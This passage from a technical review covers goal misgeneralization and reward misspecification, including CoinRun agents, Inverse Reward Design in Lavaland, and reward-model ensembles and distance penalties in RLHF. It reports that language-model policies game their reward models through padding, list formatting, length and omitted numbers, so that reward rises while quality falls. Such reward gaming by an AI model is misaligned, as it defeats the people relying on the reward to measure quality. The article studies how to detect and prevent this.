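An object that scores 1 point more than another should win about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although training did not require this.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, and goals from the first stage of training still had an effect after the second. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite bias in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The goal an agent prefers evidently depends on the details of its training. Varying the order of training tasks, or the features that stand out, might therefore be a better way to get agents that disagree than changing only the random seed, though Brown and Young did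 not test this.

### ACE: two candidate rewards

Armstrong and colleagues did compare candidate goals in CoinRun. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), belongs to a company called Aligned AI. Like DivDis, it looks for different explanations of the training data with the help of unlabelled data from the new setting:

1. Collect situations from the training levels, recording which ones earned a reward. Each consists of the last two images and the action taken.
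2. Explore 50 levels with moved coins, moving mainly to the right, and save the first 50 steps of each without any reward information.
3. Produce two hypotheses about what earned the reward in training. In CoinRun, one corresponded to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.
4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each hypothesis, and ask which is correct.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

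The person supplies one bit of information. A "prudent" version of the agent maximises the average of the two candidate rewards without this information.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

In one level, the ordinary agent jumped repeatedly against the right wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. This behavior is better evidence that the goal changed than the score alone, because the ACE agent also had extra practice on levels with moved coins, which could also have raised its score. No comparison agent had the same extra practice but a reward for going right.

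The result shows that disagreement about the reward can expose the ambiguity in CoinRun. ACE forms its hypotheses from images, not from the original agent's features, so they can involve the coin even if those features don't. But ACE still missed the coin in over a quarter of levels, and the test covered only one game. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it arrives at its two hypotheses. Finally, ACE needs some unlabelled levels in which the coin has already moved, so it couldn't protect an agent the first time the coin moved.

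### Searching for levels where the goals part

Designers who can generate levels can look for the ambiguity before they deploy the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly by the true one, and non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. The ordinary CoinRun levels are essentially non-distinguishing, so training on them gives an agent no reason to stop going right.

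A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal. Suppose returns (total rewards) lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. Such a policy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If α is 1% and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop at this policy. The policy will then fail if most levels are distinguishing after deployment.

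Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where it has the most regret. Regret is the best return any policy could achieve on a level minus the current policy's return. An adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximises regret, and the agent learns to minimise it. If the agent ignores the true goal, the adversary can concentrate on levels that distinguish that goal from a proxy, even if those levels were rare at first.

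In the ideal case, this guarantees that the agent generalises well, even if the designers don't know what the wrong goal is. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it faces after deployment.

This was tested on three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests, and may learn to collect keys it doesn't need. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to the wrong goal until enough levels distinguished it from the intended one: about 10% in the first and third mazes, and about 1% in the second. So placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels, which worked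 in CoinRun, is not a safe rule for other games.

All the regret-based methods succeeded in the first maze with 1% distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. The most advanced method, ACCEL, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and creates similar ones by making small edits. When given the highest possible return on each level, it learned the right goal in all three mazes at every positive proportion tested, down to 0.001%. If its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, it could succeed even when the original training set had none.

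The highest possible return on a level is usually unknown, so the researchers used the best return the agent had ever achieved on that level as an estimate. If the agent has always done badly on a level, this estimate makes its regret look small, and the adversary may discard a level the agent needs. In the maze with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

Measuring regret correctly also requires a reward that is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy in CoinRun, because the game gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that other reward functions may be wrong in these unusual levels, and an adversary that uses a wrong reward will train the agent towards the wrong goal.

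## Lavaland and language-model reward models: disagreement about what is rewarded

A hand-written reward, unlike the reward in CoinRun, may stop being correct when the setting changes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes the robot's reward with only dirt and grass in mind, so it includes no penalty for lava. When the robot later comes across lava, it drives straight through.

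"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat Alice's reward, the proxy, as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. She chose the proxy because it produced good behaviour on the maps she was thinking of. Other rewards would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, and any of them could be the one she meant. These candidate rewards are plausible models, and they can disagree about lava.

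### From the written reward to the true one

The reward for a route is linear. If φ lists the route's features, such as the number of cells of each terrain, and w lists the weights, the reward is w·φ. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes the robot takes in training when it follows the proxy w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if the resulting behaviour is good by her true weights w:

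P(w̃|w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

A larger β means a more careful designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate w is then

P(w|w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

There was no lava in training, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and the likelihood of the proxy doesn't depend on the weight on lava. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about it. Similarly, the taxi company's training data didn't depend on its rate for waiting.

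Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires planning a route for a different proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second treats the proxy's behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and applies an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

### A grid with three terrains

A small map is enough to follow the calculation. The robot moves one cell at a time, up, down or sideways.

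| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt |
| **Middle** | start | dirt | lava | dirt | target |
| **Bottom** | grass | grass | grass | grass | grass |

Alice's proxy gives a reward of 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each dirt cell and −4 for each grass cell. In training, the centre cell was grass. The straight route crossed two dirt cells and one grass cell, for a total reward of 4, and the route along the top crossed five dirt cells, for a total reward of 5, so the robot took the top route.

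The robot can learn something about grass from this. Suppose that β is 1 and that Alice had only two proxies to choose from, one leading to the top route and one to the straight route. If she dislikes grass as much as the proxy implies, she picks the first with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴) ≈ 0.73. If she doesn't mind grass, the straight route is worth 8 to her, and the probability falls to e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁸) ≈ 0.05. Her choice is therefore about 15 times as likely if she dislikes grass that much as if she doesn't mind it, but it gives the robot no evidence about lava.

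The centre now contains lava, and three equally likely candidates differ only in the value they assign to a lava cell, which is 0, −10 or +5.

| Route | Lava 0 | Lava −10 | Lava +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the top | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Straight across the lava | 8 | −2 | 13 | 6.3 | −2 |
| Through the grass | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

All three candidates approve of the top route, and they dispute the straight one. A robot that follows the proxy literally uses the first column and crosses the lava. So does a robot that maximises the average, because averaging over candidates is the same as planning with their average weights, which discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the route ξ that maximises

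Σ_{s in ξ} min_w w·φ(s)

where the sum runs over the cells s on the route and the minimum over a sample of candidates. This planner takes the top route.

The planner takes the worst candidate separately for each cell, whereas a less cautious version takes one worst candidate for the whole route. The two agree on this map. The per-cell version was more robust in the paper's tests, probably because a small sample then only has to include a pessimistic candidate for each terrain, rather than one candidate that is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

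Worst-case planning can go wrong because its choice depends on where zero is set on each candidate's reward scale. Suppose we measure every route relative to the straight one. The straight route is then worth 0 under all three candidates, while the top route is worth −3, 7 or −8. The top route's worst case is −8, so the less cautious version now drives into the lava, even though each candidate still ranks the two routes as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features of training behaviour worked best. With that choice, the top route is worth 0 under every candidate and the straight one is worth 3, −7 or 8. The robot then does what it did in training unless another option is better under every candidate.

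### Lavaland

The experiments used random maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, it has two sensors that always agree in training, but during the test one gives the reading for grass on lava and the other gives the reading for the target. A proxy that relies on the second sensor sends the robot to the lava. The inverse reward design robot can't tell which sensor Alice meant it to rely on, so it prefers the real target, where both sensors give the target reading. Each sensor's reading on lava is familiar and only the combination is new, as with a US tank in sunshine.

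The harder versions have no terrain labels. Each cell produces 50 numbers, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The proxy gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To implement it, Alice can either fit a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three terrains, or train a classifier for the three terrains and attach the rewards to its output.

Inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that touched lava in the simple versions. It worked nearly as well when the input was raw numbers, even though none of them labelled lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier has no output for lava, so it sometimes classifies a lava cell as "target". The robot then can't distinguish that cell from a real target when it reasons about rewards, much as in feature collapse.

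### When every new terrain is disputed

The table would be the same if the lava were fallen leaves. The robot hasn't seen leaves either, so its candidate reward functions disagree about them just as much, and it takes the detour. If the leaves are harmless, the robot scores 3 points less by taking the detour. If the new cell holds a pot of gold worth 5 points, it scores 8 points less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the pot of gold as their example.

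A broad prior makes this unavoidable. Suppose that the weight of each new terrain has an independent Gaussian prior with variance τ², and that a route crosses n₁ cells of one new terrain, n₂ of another and so on. The disagreement about the route has variance

τ²(n₁² + n₂² + …)

which depends only on how much new ground the route covers. It is a novelty score, and it ranks lava, leaves and gold equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in fact describe the result of their method as "generic incentives to avoid unseen or novel states". The same thing happened to taxi fares when any function that changes slowly enough was allowed.

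A narrower prior would restore the difference. If the robot could sense heat and knew that Alice cares about new terrain only when it can damage the robot, its candidates would agree about leaves and disagree about lava. But a narrow prior can also exclude the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and considered only rewards linear in those amounts, probably none of its candidates would match what Alice wants.

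### Wind patterns before brains

The robot could also ask Alice. If it learned the value of lava before setting out, it would earn 8, 5 or 13 depending on her answer. The average is 8.7, compared with 5 for always taking the detour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare reward functions.

Choosing the questions is the difficult part. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns what to value from labelled outcomes, such as happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones. The simplest rule that fits might give a high rating to anything human-shaped that claims to be happy, including mechanical puppets. Nobody thought to include puppets in the training set, so a safe system would have to notice the gap and ask how to rate them.

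But the training set leaves many properties ambiguous. Soares describes a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only after the programmers have lost interest. If there are 1,000 such properties and the system asks about them in random order, an average of about 500 questions will come before the one about brains. Each ambiguity is real, so better detection of disagreement would not shorten the list.

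One way to shorten it is to ask only when the answer could change the plan. The system would ask about lava on the way to the target but not about lava in a far corner of the map. This should help a robot in a small world, but it helps less with a system that searches very widely for plans. Such a search tends to push every variable missing from its objective to an extreme value, a point Soares quotes from Stuart Russell. If the best plans involve extreme winds, the answer to a question about wind could change the plan, so the system would still need to ask it.

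Soares suggests using a model of people, which in Lavaland would correspond to a better prior. A system that understands humans well may already have the information that they care more about brains than breezes, but its designers would still have to make it use that information correctly.

### Scoring a language model's answers

Reward models start with some of this knowledge because developers build them from language models already trained on a great deal of human writing. Developers then train the reward models on pairs of answers that people have compared. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, by the same formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices.

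The scores have two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model itself, known as the policy, to write answers that score highly. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, and with enough optimization the favoured answers stop resembling the ones people compared. Scores keep rising while quality falls, a problem called overoptimization. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its original probabilities.

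In 2023, two groups tested whether an ensemble of reward models could help. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways to combine five scores.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic, with one model noticing | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Sound but plain | 0.8 from all five | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Padded, with no model noticing | 3 from all five | 3 | 3 | 3 |

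The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the sound one. The other two rules penalise disagreement, so they rank the sound answer above the off-topic one. All three rules rank the padded answer first.

These rules belong to one family. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the combined score

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where the average is over plausible rewards and β is now the weight of the KL penalty. For large β this approaches the mean, and for small β the minimum. If the plausible rewards follow a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/2β, so the KL penalty determines how heavily to penalise disagreement. But if every plausible reward is 3, the formula gives 3 for any β.

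### The ensembles of 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality cheaply. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in one condition the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five small reward models that differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

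In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum or a variance penalty led to no overoptimization, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without reducing quality, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did reduce quality. Disagreement also changed as the theory predicts. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised their mean, but rose by only about 20% when the policy was penalised for variance.

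In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times for every task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy when comparing summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so all were plausible models.

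The reward models agreed much less about which answer was best. Two models with different pretraining chose different answers from 16 candidates more than half the time. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning and was greater between models with different pretraining than between models with the same pretraining.

Adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes no preference, so one member of an ensemble can score far higher than another for no meaningful reason. The minimum of their scores then always comes from the lower-scoring member. To address this before taking a minimum, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

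The table shows how often the best-of-n summary beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Where the members came from mattered more.

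### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles whose members were pretrained differently failed in ways that no rule for combining their rewards could fix. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning, roughly half the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. In each case, all the ensemble members gave the changed outputs higher rewards.

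Adding more members doesn't help with an error that all of them share. If each member's error is s + eᵢ, where s is common to all members and eᵢ is specific to member i, then subtracting one member's score from another's cancels s, so their disagreement depends only on the eᵢ. If s and each eᵢ are independent with variance 1, the error variance is 2 for a single model, 1.2 for the average of five, and 1.001 for the average of a thousand.

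*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes, in its account of recent work, that measuring how strongly members' errors correlate in pairs isn't enough to tell how often all the members fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time. In one case, either none of them is wrong or exactly two are, with all four possibilities equally likely. In the other, either all three are wrong or exactly one is, and the four possibilities are again equally likely. In both cases, the errors of any two judges are independent, but all three judges are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second case and never in the first.

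*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides fairly strong evidence that choosing an ensemble's members from different companies is not enough to prevent shared errors. The experiment trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Because the experiment averaged the verdicts, and one of the judges was the model in training, a more cautious rule might have worked for longer.

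Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but poor at showing it far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy's answers into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate the same way, as the ten networks did on the two moons. The researchers recommend methods, such as Gaussian processes, that explicitly represent how far the answers have shifted from the preference data.

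A distance term should catch some of their examples more easily than others. A single summary twice the usual length is unusual, but one answer in twelve was already a list, so an increase in lists is obvious only across a batch of answers. Among 100 answers we would expect about 8 lists, give or take 3, and 50 would be far outside that range.

### Distance in the last layer

The cheapest distance-aware reward models keep a network's features z and put a Bayesian linear layer on top, as SNGP does. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, computes the standard deviation of an answer's score as

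√(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. This is the taxi formula with differences between answers in place of rides. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) builds a similar matrix, but adds up the features of the answers themselves:

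M = λI + Σ zzᵀ

The change separates the two signals, because M measures novelty and H measures disagreement among linear rewards. Suppose both answers have some property, such as a flattering tone, in 5,000 training pairs, and neither has it in another 5,000. The property's value is 1 when present and 0 otherwise, λ is 1, and we ignore all other features. M's entry for this property is 10,001, which gives an answer with the property a standard deviation of 0.01. H's entry is only 1, which gives a standard deviation of 1. The tone is familiar from training, but no label shows whether people like it, because the two answers in a pair never differ in it.

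Neither helps if the true preference isn't linear, as with the capped taxi fares. In the summary data, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and a linear reward can extend that preference with high confidence to summaries twice as long, whether or not people would like them.

In the 2024 paper, the score tracked the gap between estimated and true reward, so it signalled overoptimization. *RewardUQ* tested more methods but did not train any policies with them. It compared a Bayesian linear layer, ensembles of small networks on fixed features, ensembles that adapt the whole language model, and dropout, using base models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each method gave every answer a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counted as confident if the two answers' ranges did not overlap. Confident predictions earned a method points if they were right and lost it points if they were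 wrong.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on one of three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that relied on fixed features did much better with a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with a general language model. Feature quality was also the most important factor for image classifiers.

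*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies SNGP to preferences, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and refers uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model instead of a person. One version was 87.3% accurate on RewardBench and 68.0% on the harder RM-Bench, so a reward model can have a Gaussian process layer and still be useful. However, as in SNGP's test on chatbot requests, the method normalizes only one layer near the output, so it offers little protection against feature collapse.

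Uncertainty has been less successful at choosing which comparisons people should label. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that picking pairs by ensemble disagreement did no better than picking them at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared one pretrained model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) tries again with a Bayesian final layer of about 512 parameters, but it also keeps the language model fixed, so all its plausible rewards share the same features.

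### A Mahalanobis penalty

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, add distance to the reward directly. Their reward model, InfoRM, first squeezes each answer into a short list of numbers s. Training rewards s for predicting people's preferences and penalises it for containing any other information about the answer. They then record s for ordinary answers, written by the policy before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ. During reinforcement learning, the policy maximises

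r − γ√((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ))

The second term is a Mahalanobis distance. Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty amounts to a form of pessimism about the reward, and the linear case shows why. Suppose the learned reward is ŵ·(s − μ), and call another weight vector w plausible if its scores differ from the learned ones by a standard deviation of at most γ on ordinary answers. The lowest score that any plausible w gives to s is then exactly

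ŵ·(s − μ) − γ√((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ))

Using the distance penalty therefore amounts to optimizing for the worst case over rewards that nearly agree on familiar answers. The Lavaland planner does the same kind of worst-case optimization, but here the reference point is ordinary behaviour.

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4 label answers that exploited the reward model. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, these answers were consistently far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's features, while answers that did not exploit it stayed close even after reinforcement learning. A standard reward model's features did not show this pattern, so adding a distance term to an existing reward model may detect very little.

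The next table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with the penalty won and lost, according to GPT-4. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Llama 2, helpfulness | Llama 2, harmlessness | Mistral, helpfulness | Mistral, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9 / 13.6 | 57.2 / 10.5 | 47.5 / 16.2 | 50.4 / 19.3 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 45.5 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 14.9 | 61.9 / 14.3 | 62.2 / 14.1 |
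| Ensemble, variance penalty | 50.3 / 15.9 | 56.5 / 10.8 | 56.1 / 15.6 | 59.4 / 15.5 |
| InfoRM without the penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 |

InfoRM beat every ensemble by a clear margin. The last row isolates the effect of the distance term, which is smaller, especially for helpfulness with Llama 2, so much of the improvement came from the features. GPT-4 both judged this comparison and labelled the exploitative answers, so any bias it has could affect both results.

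The distance can also be used to monitor training. If s follows a Gaussian, the squared distance has a known distribution, so each answer has a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag answers with a p-value below 0.01 and track the share flagged. That share should be about 1% for ordinary answers, and a rise is a reason to stop early.

Compressing the features also partly answers Soares's worry. A reward model that has discarded everything irrelevant to the preferences in its data will not flag changes in wind patterns. But what it discards depends on the same labels that left out brains, so it may also have discarded a property that people would care about.
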